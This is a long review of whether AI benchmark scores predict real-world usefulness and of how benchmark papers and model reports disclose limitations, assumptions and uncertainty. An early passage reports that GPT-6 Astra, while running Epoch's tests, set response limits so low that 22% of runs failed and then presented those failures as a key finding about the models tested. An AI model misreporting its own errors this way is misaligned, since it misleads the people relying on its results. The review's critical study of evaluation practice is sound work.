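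*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for the lead, each satisfying 65% of the items on the checklists for employees. Their scores on the index were also close, at 166 and 164 respectively, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. A prediction of a near tie at Epoch's office based on the index would therefore have been correct.

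The index alone, though, could not show whether either model was good enough to do the work unaided, and on these tasks neither was. Epoch's staff would have rejected or sent back every piece if a colleague had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to reply, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about the models. In a later round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the successors of both earlier ones. The two successors led the index, but none of the six met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

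Epoch's tasks are few, and all come from one organisation. GDPx, a benchmark from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, is broader, with 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, made with 14 specialist partners. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it weak at software engineering.

Its predecessor had a similar weakness on Epoch's index. When Lee broke the index down by subject, GPT-6 Astra was ahead on mathematics but behind Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering, 164 to 167. For a software company, the software engineering score would have been a better guide than either overall ranking.

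### When scores do carry over

Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task from Epoch's test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. The test result predicted usefulness because the test differed little from actual use. The task came from Epoch's own work, and the people who needed the charts judged them.

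In METR's study, failing the tests was strong evidence that maintainers would reject a change, since they would have accepted a failing change for only one problem in 27. Passing was much weaker evidence that they would accept it. If this pattern is general, a low benchmark score is a safer reason to reject a model than a high score is to adopt one. The pattern should hold where a benchmark checks something necessary, such as whether the program runs, but leaves out other things users need.

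Benchmark scores seem to be a better guide to large differences between models than to small ones. METR says it is not telling people to stop comparing models by their benchmark results. The maintainers accepted more of the newer models' work, though acceptance perhaps improved more slowly than the automated scores did; METR considers its evidence on the speed weak. According to Pipeline Mag's summary of Hua's study, adopting a coding agent increased the amount of merged work far more than switching to a better one. Benchmarks can identify models that are no use to a developer because they cannot write working code. Among models that can, the developer's habits and the project's rules may matter more than the remaining differences in score.

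Epoch AI expects progress on benchmarks of economically valuable tasks to go along with real usefulness, though this is a forecast rather than a measurement. Because the tasks in these benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained, Epoch thinks high scores would mean that people delegate more of their work to AI, not that AI automates whole professions.

The gap between benchmark and use may depend more on the person working with the model than on the field. In the medical trial, a layperson had to know which symptoms to mention and then recognise the right answer among several wrong ones. At Epoch, a specialist received a finished chart and could quickly tell whether it was good. Coding falls in between, because a maintainer can spot bad code and send it back, though this takes time. If so, a tax authority could trust a benchmark more when choosing a model to draft letters for its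 experts to correct than when choosing one to answer the public. The studies differ in many other ways, including the age of the models, so nobody has yet isolated this factor.

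## What do published evaluations say about their own limits?

Developers can warn readers when they know that a benchmark ignores what patients do with an answer or what a software project expects of its code. Several conferences now require them to address limitations in writing. EMNLP and ACL, two leading conferences on language technology, made a "Limitations" section compulsory in 2022 and 2023 respectively. NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, has authors fill in a checklist. The copy at the end of *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) encourages a separate limitations section and notes that results "often depend on implicit assumptions, which should be articulated".

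Almost all authors comply with the rule requiring a limitations section. In *What Limits Us?*, Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026) checked 15,944 papers accepted at EMNLP and ACL after the rule took effect. Their software flagged 136 papers as lacking the section, but a manual check showed that 41 of these were software errors. Of the other 95, 50 discussed limitations elsewhere in the text, and the researchers found no such discussion in the remaining 45. At EMNLP 2022, 30 of 1,376 papers broke the rule, and at EMNLP 2025 none of 3,214 did.

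A rule like this can ensure that a paper has a limitations section, but not that the section is useful. Thaeprasit and colleagues sorted the contents of these sections into 18 kinds of limitation and seven categories of other material, such as plans for future work and strengths of the method. Their sample covers all kinds of language research, so we can't tell from it what benchmark developers in particular disclose.

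### What benchmark papers disclose

For *Measuring what Matters*, their review of language-model benchmarks, Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 in six conference series. They used keywords to narrow these to 2,189 and a language model to screen out all but 522. Then 29 specialists read those 522 and kept 445. One main reviewer then answered a fixed set of questions about each article.

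About half of the articles (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity, but the reviewers set a low bar. They gave credit to developers who used real coding problems, and also to some who only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better.

Evidence about the setting was scarcer, with only 31.2% of the articles comparing the benchmark with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, such as turning someone's question into a working database query. Another 28.5% relied entirely on constructed tasks, such as questions about what the characters in a made-up conversation believe. A constructed task can be sensible, but someone choosing a model for a helpline needs to know how much it differs from a real call.

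Most developers (78.2%) defined what they were trying to measure. Nearly half of those definitions covered disputed concepts, such as harmlessness, that another developer might reasonably have defined differently.

For 46 of the articles, a second reviewer answered the questions independently. The average kappa was 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to two reviewers giving the same answer for about 76% of articles. The 53.4% figure is therefore only precise enough to support "about half".

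*BetterBench*, an earlier audit by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024), scored fewer benchmarks against more criteria. It covered 24 benchmarks, most of them well known, and 46 criteria. At least two people scored each benchmark and then had to agree on the scores. A benchmark got 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 for mentioning it without meeting it, and 0 otherwise. The average for documentation was 10.1, close to the score for partly meeting a criterion. Documentation includes limitations and normative assumptions, but also the licence and code comments, so a benchmark could score well even if its developers wrote little about its limits.

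BetterBench's scores varied widely between benchmarks. MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, came last with a weighted average of 5.5, while GPQA, a set of hard science questions, scored 11.0. Companies announcing new models had reported results on the two side by side without mentioning the difference. BetterBench cautions that its own scores are a minimum assurance of quality and are not enough to judge whether a benchmark suits a particular use.

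Chance variation in results is probably the simplest limit to disclose, since it takes only repeated runs or a margin of error. Of the 24 benchmarks in BetterBench, 14 had neither. In the review of 445 benchmarks, 16.0% of articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) examined more recent papers, from 2024 to 2026, in which a language model grades the answers. Among the papers to which the questions applied, about 46% reported uncertainty and about 20% reported replication.

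In all three audits, more than half of the work gave no measure of uncertainty. Many of the results may still be right, and *Ask Which, Not How Good* notes that "Disclosure being absent is not the same as conclusions being wrong". The figures don't show that practice is improving, because the audits chose their papers differently and asked slightly different questions. A language model did the coding for *Ask Which, Not How Good*. It had to quote the passage that answered each question or record "not stated", and human checks agreed with it about 88% of the time. The researchers had already rejected two simpler programs, partly because these could not tell repeated training of a model from repeated testing.

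### Disclaimers and blind spots

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 94% included some acknowledgment of uncertainty, typically a disclaimer. Only 34% seem to have also listed particular risks they did not cover.

The word "seem" is necessary because the paper's phrase "explicitly specify the risks they uncover" is ambiguous. "Uncover" probably means "leave uncovered", since the phrase comes in a recommendation about documenting blind spots and the examples that follow are problems such as test questions leaking into training data. The phrase could also refer to risks that a benchmark brings to light.

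Specific limitations are more useful than general disclaimers to anyone who wants to use a result. In the same review, 68% of the benchmarks tested only single exchanges with a model. Suppose a company runs a chatbot that talks to customers for half an hour at a time. If the developers of a benchmark write that they did not test manipulation over several turns, the company knows to run that test itself, which it would not learn from a disclaimer that no benchmark can guarantee safety.

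Some assumptions are harder to spot because they are built into the score. Most of the 210 benchmarks count responses as either safe or unsafe, which treats every failure as equally bad. Only 36 distinguish between degrees of harm, and 14 of those justify the scale with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. For the other 22, the developers used their own judgement, asked a language model or gave no reason.

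Yu and colleagues also show how a developer could replace one common disclaimer with a number. Users make some kinds of harmful request far more often than others, and a refusal rate on a benchmark doesn't reflect this. They suggest a correction:

*estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries in that category*

Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, refused 80.6% of the benchmark's requests for sexual content and 84.8% of those about violence and extremism, so it looks about equally safe on both. In WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, 5.93% of queries fell into the first category and 0.79% into the second. The formula gives about 1.15% of all queries for sexual content and 0.12% for violence and extremism, nearly a tenfold difference. (The paper's main table swaps the two categories, but its appendix has them the right way round.)

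The correction works only if the benchmark's requests are about as hard to refuse as the ones users really make, and if WildChat's users resemble the deployer's. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset has sampling bias and offer the result as an illustration. A deployer with its own conversation records could estimate the second term more accurately.

Yu and colleagues' percentages are rougher than those from the review of 445 benchmarks. They gathered papers from conferences and preprints and read them in batches until they stopped finding new patterns, after about 160 papers, then continued to 210 to be sure. This method is good for finding the range of practices but less suited to estimating how common each one is, and they describe their exact counts as indicative. The gap between 94% and 34% is wide enough that it would probably still appear in a better sample.

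### Reports on frontier models

Many consequential evaluations never appear as conference papers. Companies and outside evaluators publish them as reports on the most capable models, and no conference rule makes them include a section on limitations. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, examined 20 such reports from between October 2023 and February 2025. The reports came from model developers such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, and from third parties such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. For each type of information, a report got 2 for a comprehensive account, 1 for a minimal one and 0 for none. Counting the scores for three of these types gives the following picture:

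| | Comprehensive | Minimal | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for methodological choices | 4 | 14 | 2 |
| Limitations | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Assumptions | 0 | 12 | 8 |

All of the 20 reports acknowledged limitations except Mistral's 2023 report and the report on DeepSeek's R1 model. Twelve stated at least some assumptions, but none did so comprehensively. In contrast, the 25 papers on evaluation practice that Staufer and colleagues also surveyed emphasized assumptions more than limitations. Stating assumptions was a central recommendation in 23 of them, compared with 12 for acknowledging limitations.

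Suppose an evaluator has two weeks to test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, and the model fails every time. If the report states only the limitation that testing lasted two weeks, readers have to work out the assumption that criminals with more time, or with better software around the model, would also fail. Whether the model is safe to release depends on whether that assumption is true.

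Even the limitations that evaluators stated were mostly general and seldom linked to particular choices of method. Staufer and colleagues contrast two documents. The developers of Aya, Cohere's multilingual model, discussed in detail how their prompting techniques, transfer between languages and the chain of evaluation tools might have affected the results. An OpenAI system card (a report that accompanies a model's release) covered only limits on what the company had tested, such as its inability to use classified information. That is a real limitation, but disclosing it doesn't help readers judge the tests OpenAI did run.

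Reports from the same company differed considerably. Google DeepMind's four documents had average scores ranging from 0.56 for the Gemma 2 model card to 1.44 for the Gemini 1.5 paper, across the nine types of information that Staufer and colleagues looked for. Only seven of the 20 reports specified the evaluators' resources, such as model access, computing power and time, and none of the 20 gave an obsolescence criterion.

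The scores measure how much a report discloses, not how good the evaluation is. For example, an evaluator who explained that nobody had reviewed the work would get full marks for reporting on review. The three-point scale also hides a lot of variation between reports, as the contrast between Aya and the OpenAI card suggests. The newest report in the sample is almost two years old, so the counts describe the models and reporting practices of that time.

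### What a completeness score of 10.7% means

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiled about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 635 benchmarks, and used an automatic count to measure how completely each benchmark was documented. As of June 2026, the median completeness was 10.7%.

The score is an average over 28 fields. Some describe the benchmark, including its goal, intended users, known limitations and inappropriate uses, data sources, and how to interpret its results. Others describe a reported result, such as its value and whether the model's own developer reported it. A simple field counts as 1 if it contains anything and 0 if it is empty. A field with several parts counts as the share of parts filled in.

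A score of 10.7% means that three of 28 fields were filled, but the typical developer may have published information that belonged in the other 25. The benchmark descriptions come from Auto-BenchmarkCards, a separate tool that collects a benchmark's paper and web pages and uses a language model to turn them into a card. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching card. For the other 424, the fields that depend on a card stayed empty regardless of what the developers had written. The median benchmark is almost certainly among these 424, since they make up two thirds of the total.

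The results for GPT-5 show that the completeness measure mainly separates benchmarks that the tool had processed from benchmarks that it hadn't. Organisations had reported GPT-5's scores on 118 benchmarks. The 64 with a card were 93% complete on average, and the rest 11%. Two of the 28 fields are empty throughout the database: a link to a plan registered before the test, and a note on whether the benchmark is still in use. The highest possible score was therefore 26 fields, or 93%. Practically all the benchmarks with a card reached it, while those without one stayed near the bottom.

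A high completeness score also doesn't show that a benchmark's limitations are well documented. Auto-BenchmarkCards checks that the content of a card is accurate but not that it is comprehensive. One vague sentence fills the limitations field as well as a careful page would, and a caveat that appears only in the discussion of results may be left off the card. Reuel and colleagues warn that completeness measures documentation, not the rigour of the evaluation. Their conclusion that benchmark documentation is thin may well be right, but the audits in which people read the papers are better evidence for it.

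Their other main finding is that 96.5% of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting needed to run the test again. For most benchmarks, they required only the maximum response length and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. These settings can greatly affect results. In Epoch AI's pilot experiment, for example, too low a limit on response length spoiled runs.

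This figure, too, partly depends on where the data came from. Some of it comes from public leaderboards, which may list a score without settings that a paper gives elsewhere. For benchmarks that test models as agents, two further fields were missing from every result, which may be due to how the database was filled. The most informative comparison covers 180 pairs of model and benchmark for which both the model's developer and someone else had reported a score. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the others' contained 16.6% of them on average.

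### How specific the caveats are

These counts can't show whether a caveat would help someone make a decision. Judging that requires reading the wording. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), which presents an early version of an industry consortium's safety benchmark, notes in a passage on earlier work that critics have faulted some benchmarks for "low ecological validity", meaning that the tests don't resemble real-world data. It says the benchmark's developers aim to take such concerns into account. This is a fair comment in a review of other people's benchmarks, but it would be generic as a caveat because it names no users, setting or feature of the test that a reader could check.

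In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) audited twelve papers, including the one for SWE-bench, the set of programming problems from which SWE-bench Verified was drawn. To see whether a reader could tell exactly what the developers had run, they scored each paper from 0 to 1 on five points: the version of the benchmark, the software around the model, the model's settings, the cost, and the reasons for failures. Eight papers on agents averaged 0.38, and none disclosed the cost of running the models. The papers for four older benchmarks, including GSM8K, averaged 0.66. The two averages are not fully comparable, since a list of questions has no tools or software environment to describe.

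SWE-bench reports that it has 2,294 problems, that each model produced one patch (a proposed change to the code) per problem, and that the model always chose the most likely next word. It does not give a version number for the problems or the grader, or say when the models were tested. The date matters because a company can change the model behind a name such as GPT-4 without announcing it, and a later researcher could get a different result without knowing why.

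The most important assumption is in the scoring rule. If a patch applies and all the tests pass, the developers write, "we consider the proposed solution to have successfully resolved the issue". This definition is an outcome assumption, stated plainly enough that others could test it, as METR did with its maintainers' reviews. Readers who want to know whether a model's code is fit to merge can at least see which assumption to question.

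The audit itself needs some caution, partly because one person did the scoring in a single pass. SWE-bench got 0 for the software around the model because its paper describes no agent, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi accept that another auditor might have marked this point as not applicable. Elsewhere they contradict this reading by crediting the same paper with introducing an agent, SWE-agent.

Alongside their advice, Yu and colleagues present a small benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. They explain that they chose this population because risks vary with age and region. They also list the kinds of conversation the benchmark covers, in which a teenager may state the problem openly, hint at it, present it as role-play or reveal it over several turns.

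One of their caveats concerns the use of a language model to grade the replies. When an expert also graded 30 of them, the two agreed exactly on 77%. They mostly disagreed where the expert read beyond the literal meaning of the words. This suggests that the grades are least reliable where meaning is implicit, which could be useful to someone running a counselling service. But with only 30 replies, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 88%.

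They are less clear about a more striking result. They estimate that the "potential-harm burden" of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol in scenarios about suicide attempts is about 14 times that of Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5. They warn that this does not measure actual clinical harm, but readers are more likely to conclude, wrongly, that one model gives much worse replies than the other. Both models' replies fell below the threshold for a good reply in 12.5% of cases. The difference comes mainly from the estimate that ChatGPT reaches 59% of these users and Claude 3%. A careful reader can find this in the accompanying table, but someone who sees only the headline figure probably won't.

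The benchmark's description also lists "simulator models" among the details kept in its online repository, so language models apparently played the teenagers. The description includes no warning that real teenagers may behave differently. This omission is substantial for a test of conversations, because simulated patients were a poor guide to real ones in the British medical trial.

*Auditing the Audit* (2026), a study of what goes wrong when researchers check the validity of benchmarks, has the most precise caveats of the four. For example, the researchers measured how often models refused requests in XSTest by searching the replies for ten word patterns. They state in their limitations section that they did not check against human judgement how many refusals this search missed. Readers can therefore tell that the true refusal rate may be higher than the reported one. Someone could check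 this in an afternoon by reading a hundred replies.

The same section covers CrowS-Pairs and BBQ, two social bias benchmarks that did not suit the study's method. The study reports scores for both but states that these are not claims about the benchmarks' validity. Few caveats explicitly rule out the use readers would naturally make of a result. All of these warnings concern the scoring, however. A bank that wanted to know whether a model would turn away honest customers could trust the refusal count more after checking it by hand, but it would still have to find out whether its customers ask the kinds of questions XSTest contains.

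## Do developers know the limits, and why is so much left out?

When a limitations section is thin, the developers may not have known what their benchmark leaves out, or they may have known and not written it down. The difference matters to anyone who wants fuller reports, because a checklist can remind developers of limits they forgot but does little when they have a reason to leave them out.

The most direct evidence of what developers know comes from Li and colleagues, who interviewed five safety benchmark developers for about an hour each between November 2025 and January 2026. Four of the five were working in industry at the time. The developers readily named threats to external validity. Three said they expected the meaning of "safe" to change over time and between settings. One gave the example of bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic and Wegovy. This advice had recently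 spread online, and an older benchmark of harmful content would probably miss it.

The interviewers planned to ask about this kind of change and had a made-up scenario ready for anyone who had not encountered it, so the subject was almost certain to come up. The developers were more concerned about other problems. They raised leakage, where test questions end up in a model's training data, even though the interviewers had tried to exclude it. They also worried about saturation, where the leading models all score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them, and about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it.

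All three make a benchmark less useful over time. But even a new, secret and difficult benchmark can suit tax advisers better than callers to a helpline.

The developers' actions at work may be better evidence that they knew the limits of benchmarks than what they said about them. Those in industry made their own safety decisions using internal tests, not published benchmarks. They based these tests on red-teaming, records of real use and user complaints. One often found safety benchmarks "quite lacking" and feared that they gave companies "a false sense" of safety. Developers who build benchmarks but rely on internal tests have presumably noticed the limits, although internal tests also have the advantage of fitting the company's product. The developers knew much less about how outsiders used their work. Even the two who had adapted or piloted a benchmark with real clients wanted more feedback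 on whether anyone had adopted it.

Five interviews cannot show how common any of this is. If 30% of developers held a view, a random sample of five would include none of them about one time in six. Even if all five agreed on something, perhaps only half of all developers would. This sample was also not random. Li and colleagues add that people in interviews like to appear competent, which would make them seem more aware of problems than they are.

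*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and more critical study. The researchers interviewed 22 people who design or evaluate red-teaming datasets (collections of prompts meant to provoke harmful replies). They conclude that the way these practitioners think about risk leads them to overlook the context of use, the type of interaction and who the user is. The practitioners tended to treat harm as the result of a single prompt, while the researchers also saw it arising over several turns of a conversation and between languages and cultures.

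The two studies are compatible, because a developer can know that settings differ and say so when asked, yet not think about it while choosing prompts.

### When raters disagree

Anyone who builds a safety benchmark has to deal with raters who disagree about what is harmful, and the five developers were divided over what this disagreement means.

Some developers saw disagreement between raters as an error to remove. One, with more than ten years' experience, had found serious disagreement even in some of the most-cited image classification benchmarks, where anyone can check a label by looking at the picture. He expected worse disagreement in safety and wanted the field to work on fixing it. The developer who organised training sessions and repeated rounds of labelling for his psychiatrists was acting on the same view.

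Another developer called safety "definitely a subjective thing". She pointed out that people in a Western country may notice different stereotypes than people elsewhere. If raters from two countries disagree about a joke, training them more would only teach one group to give the other's answer. She wanted a benchmark to cover the whole range of views.

Each view fits some cases. If a rater labels the same reply harmful one day and harmless another, the instructions are probably unclear or the rater is tired, and averaging or training will help. If two raters are each consistent but disagree with each other, the disagreement is more likely to be about values. A developer could tell these cases apart by having raters label some replies twice, though this means extra labelling.

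How developers handle disagreement among raters affects what readers learn about a benchmark's limits. Li and colleagues note that developers of safety benchmarks often set a minimum level of agreement and exclude cases that fall below it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 cases fall below the minimum and the developer drops them. A model that handles 760 of the remaining 800 correctly scores 95%. If a deployer later applies its own judgment of what is right to the 200 dropped cases, the model's score on all 1,000 could be anywhere from 76% to 96%. A helpline can't drop its difficult callers, so it would want to know how many cases the developer removed and what they were like.

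### Where the thinking gets recorded

Staufer and colleagues, who examined the reports on frontier models, also interviewed people in the field. Their interview guide included a question for evaluation developers, "Do you consider the limitations and assumptions of your evals process?", and a follow-up about where that thinking is recorded, if at all. They included the same question for managers and for people who explain evaluations to policymakers, and gave the "specific downstream application context on which the benchmark is contingent" as an example.

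The published findings do not directly show whether evaluators keep their assumptions in a shared document, in scattered messages or only in their heads. Staufer and colleagues held half-hour interviews with ten people from companies, non-profit organisations and government. They left out two off-the-record interviews because they could not confirm in time what they were allowed to attribute. Their account of the other eight covers how to judge an evaluator's quality, how much time evaluations get and who reads the reports.

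The nearest evidence comes from machine learning in general. For *Talking About the Assumption in the Room* (2025), Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners, mostly engineers, data scientists and managers, and asked them to analyse aloud the wording of passages from the documentation of three language models. The researchers concluded that practitioners record assumptions "nebulously", and that this is one of the main reasons people are confused about what their assumptions are and what to do about them.

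Part of the problem is that people don't recognize their own assumptions as assumptions. Mothilal and colleagues treat assumptions as an argument's premises, which the person making the argument may never have put into words. In their example, a developer leaves certain sources of text out of the training data, and a colleague who works on safety later has to reconstruct why. Similarly, the tax advisers who put every relevant fact into their questions saw this as the normal way to write a question, and they would be unlikely to list "callers will mention everything important" among their assumptions.

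Existing forms may not help much with this. Mothilal and colleagues note that most documentation toolkits only prompt people to list their assumptions, and that little research has examined how practitioners respond.

### What counts as a limitation

*REAL ML* (2022) is the fullest study of why researchers leave limits out, and one of the oldest. In it, Smith, Amershi and colleagues developed guided exercises for finding and describing the limitations of machine learning research, and improved them over three rounds with 30 researchers.

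In the first round, 20 machine learning researchers each brought one of their own papers, which the interviewer had read beforehand. They described their past difficulties and then used the latest draft of the exercises to search the paper for limitations. In the second, six researchers who also had expertise in fields such as psychology or research ethics commented on habits that insiders might take for granted. In the third, four more researchers worked alone through a nearly finished version of the exercises, using their own unpublished papers, and answered a survey. The first group volunteered through social media, so they were probably more interested in limitations than most of their colleagues.

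They disagreed about what a limitation is. One said it was anything that would "put an asterisk" on the conclusion, and that every piece of research has some. A theorist defined it as an assumption that the result depends on. Others saw limitations as vulnerabilities and a mark of poor work, so they were less keen to list them. Before they saw the exercises, many thought only of generalisability (whether a result holds elsewhere) or robustness (whether it survives small changes).

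The sharpest disagreement was over "known unknowns", things researchers know they have not tested. One participant had evaluated a model on a dataset of Western music and regarded the lack of testing on other music as a limitation. An expert in social science methods wanted all such gaps made "very explicit". A cognitive psychologist thought speculative warnings could do harm, and compared them to health advice for pregnant women that lasted for decades before anyone checked it and found no risk.

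Her objection is partly right about vague warnings, but accepting it would also exclude what a deployer most needs to know. Whether callers will follow an assistant's advice is a known unknown for almost every benchmark. A developer who takes "limitation" to mean a demonstrated flaw would omit it in good faith and still comply with a rule that asks for "limitations".

Junior researchers had much more trouble recognising limitations than senior ones, partly because few published papers discussed them and they had to learn from their supervisors. Senior researchers were more confident, perhaps overly so. Two who reported no difficulty could define a limitation only as something like a lack of generalisability or robustness.

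Prompting seems to help researchers notice limitations. The theorist was pleasantly surprised to find new limitations in their own paper after reading a list of common types. Smith and colleagues also found that it worked better to begin with the decisions behind a study, such as the choice of data or metric, because people who saw the list first tended to stick to its examples. All four researchers in the last round felt that the exercises had better prepared them to write about limitations. Four people's opinions are weak evidence that such a tool improves papers, but the interviews show that researchers miss limitations they can recognise when asked the right question.

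### Fear of reviewers

Over half of the participants in the same study mentioned the fear that admitting limitations would get a paper rejected. One complained that listing too few could get a paper rejected, but "mentioning too many limitations is also grounds for rejection". This researcher disclosed only some known limitations, to avoid giving reviewers "fuel". Another usually stopped at three or four, partly for the same reason. A third had left out limitations that were important for their possible harm to society, because other papers in the field did not mention such things.

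Some researchers admit that they knowingly withhold limitations, and these admissions are fairly credible because people rarely volunteer such things about themselves. The pressure to withhold comes from advisers as well as reviewers. Two junior researchers recalled their own advisers telling them that they had listed too many limitations.

Developers may be especially reluctant to write down limits on the setting. Several participants had played down or omitted limitations because reviewers value work that applies widely, and one admitted to overstating how general the work was "even if it isn't necessarily true". A benchmark of "tax knowledge" sounds more important than a benchmark of how well models answer complete questions from professional advisers. The second description would be more useful to the tax authority, but the developer might expect reviewers to prefer the first.

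Smith and colleagues did not test whether reviewers actually penalize papers for admitting limitations, and they call for research on how reviewers respond to franker papers. Testing this would require showing reviewers the same paper with and without some of its stated limitations and comparing their scores.

Conferences have tried to reassure authors that they will not be penalized for disclosing limitations. The 2024 NeurIPS checklist, reproduced in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024), says that authors might fear rejection if they are completely honest, but that they would be worse off if reviewers found a limitation the paper had not acknowledged. It adds that reviewers will be "specifically instructed to not penalize honesty concerning limitations". The checklist attached to *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026)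 uses the same wording. A prompt for AI reviewers in *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark of such systems, similarly states that authors should generally be "rewarded rather than punished" for being open about limitations.

These instructions confirm that conference organisers take the fear seriously. They are not evidence that reviewers follow them, or that authors believe they do.

### What changed when the section became compulsory

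Language technology conferences went further than a checklist by requiring papers to include a limitations section. Thaeprasit and colleagues collected 16,067 of these sections from papers accepted at ACL and EMNLP between 2020 and 2025. Fewer than 10% of papers had one while it was optional, but nearly all did as soon as it became compulsory.

Such a sudden change suggests that most authors could already write about limitations but had lacked a reason to. Some had probably been discussing them elsewhere in their papers, which these figures do not count, so disclosure likely rose less than the number of headings did.

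The compulsory sections are short, with a median length that has stayed between 138 and 150 words since EMNLP 2022. The median was 191 words at ACL 2021, when the sections were optional. The average section mentioned 1.63 kinds of limitation at ACL 2020 and 3.02 at EMNLP 2025, which leaves roughly 50 words for each kind, including any justification.

Lack of space may be one reason. Participants in the *REAL ML* study complained about page limits and did not know whether to explain one limitation properly or mention several in passing. One said that colleagues kept asking for a kind of "Richter scale" to tell them which limitations were serious enough to come first. The researcher with the Western music dataset had a different reason. They could have written two more pages about it but decided that this "would probably be a waste of time for the ML research audience".

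The content of these sections has also changed. In 2020, about 30% of them mentioned a limit on the scope of the study, and by 2025 more than 65% did. The fastest-growing type concerns the size of the models tested, as when authors write that their findings may not hold for larger models. Such a statement is true and easy to make. A deployer can learn from it which models the researchers used, but not whether the test represents the deployer's users.

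Limitations of scope overtook limitations of method as the most common kind almost exactly when the limitations section became compulsory. Thaeprasit and colleagues warn against concluding that authors who had to write something chose the safest thing to admit, because large language models were spreading through the field in the same period and may have changed which limitations the research had.

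They also looked for signs that authors soften their admissions. They used a language model to sort the statements in each section by type, then examined which types came next to each other. When a different type of statement immediately followed a limitation, it was a plan for future work 40.2% of the time, compared with 32.8% if the statements within each section were in random order. When a different type came just before a limitation, it was a report of strong results 17.5% of the time, compared with 11.8% in random order.

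These differences are clear but modest, and the order of sentences reveals little about motives. Researchers may mention future work to change the subject politely or to show others exactly what to test next. In 8.2% of cases, the statement after the limitation described something the researchers had already done to address it, which is useful to readers. The least helpful sections stated no limitation. Thaeprasit and colleagues found 90 of these among papers from 2025, or 1.4% of that year's total. In the ones they checked by hand, the limitation appeared only as a suggestion for future research, such as extending the work to other cases, and readers had to infer that the study had not covered those cases.

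Some evidence supports the suspicion that authors use stock phrases. Of 1,160 combinations of research area and type of limitation, only 32 were significantly more or less common than the average for the field would predict. Papers on how people interact with language technology, for example, mentioned social and ethical risks almost six times as often as expected. Thaeprasit and colleagues take the remaining 97% as a sign that limitations are much the same across research areas. This is a little too strong, because many of the combinations are rare and they used a strict test, so they could have missed real differences.

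A compulsory section therefore seems to overcome silence better than it overcomes brevity or caution.

### Time, readers and reward

People who write company and third-party reports don't face conference reviewers, but they have other reasons to write little. An evaluation developer at a large AI laboratory told Staufer and colleagues that reports lack detail partly because time is short and partly because people believe the technical details are enough to show an evaluation's quality. The developer was describing how companies select and train evaluators, so the remark applies to assumptions and limitations only by extension.

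Others described a more general shortage of time. Evaluators get access to a model shortly before its release, when the company wants to launch it, and one interviewee called the situation chaotic. Time evaluators spend explaining the test leaves them less time to run it. Staufer and colleagues accept that the fuller reports they recommend would add to the burden, especially for small organisations.

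The interviewees also broadly agreed that writers assume a technical audience, and that other evaluators use the reports more than policymakers, who often read them only at a high level. A writer can reasonably leave out what every evaluator knows, such as that failing to find a dangerous ability in two weeks does not rule it out, but a policymaker may be reassured by the same result. Researchers in the *REAL ML* study similarly worried about wasting readers' time with limitations that nearly all machine learning papers share.

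Incentives come up most clearly in interviews with companies and non-profit organisations that build models. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues held ten such interviews in September 2025, each lasting 45 to 90 minutes, and asked why developers do or don't evaluate and report things like bias, privacy and environmental impact. One developer at a for-profit company said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

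Concern for their reputation led companies to examine some problems and keep quiet about others. Interviewees said that companies test heavily for toxic content because an offensive reply would embarrass them. Their environmental impact could embarrass them too, but the easiest way to avoid that is to publish nothing. One interviewee said the subject had become "touchy" and companies "just don't report anything". Another described bias as "something we downplay" in the current political climate.

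The interviews fit what Reuel and colleagues found in 186 reports that developers published with their models. The researchers scored how much detail the reports gave on seven social topics, from 0 to 3, and found that reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Meta described its bias tests in detail for several earlier models but only vaguely for the most recent one in the sample. Because Meta had given this detail before, it was probably able to do so again.

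Other topics are likely left out because developers lack the means to assess them. Interviewees said that no good tests existed for much of what they might report, and one mentioned a shortage of research staff to run them. Reuel and colleagues attribute the near-absence of reporting on privacy and on data labellers' working conditions partly to this lack of reliable methods.

They also compare reports by developers, which averaged 0.77, with those by third parties, which averaged 2.64. The comparison exaggerates the difference in openness, because the researchers found the third-party studies by searching for work on these same topics. A paper about bias will naturally describe its bias test in more detail than a product announcement does.

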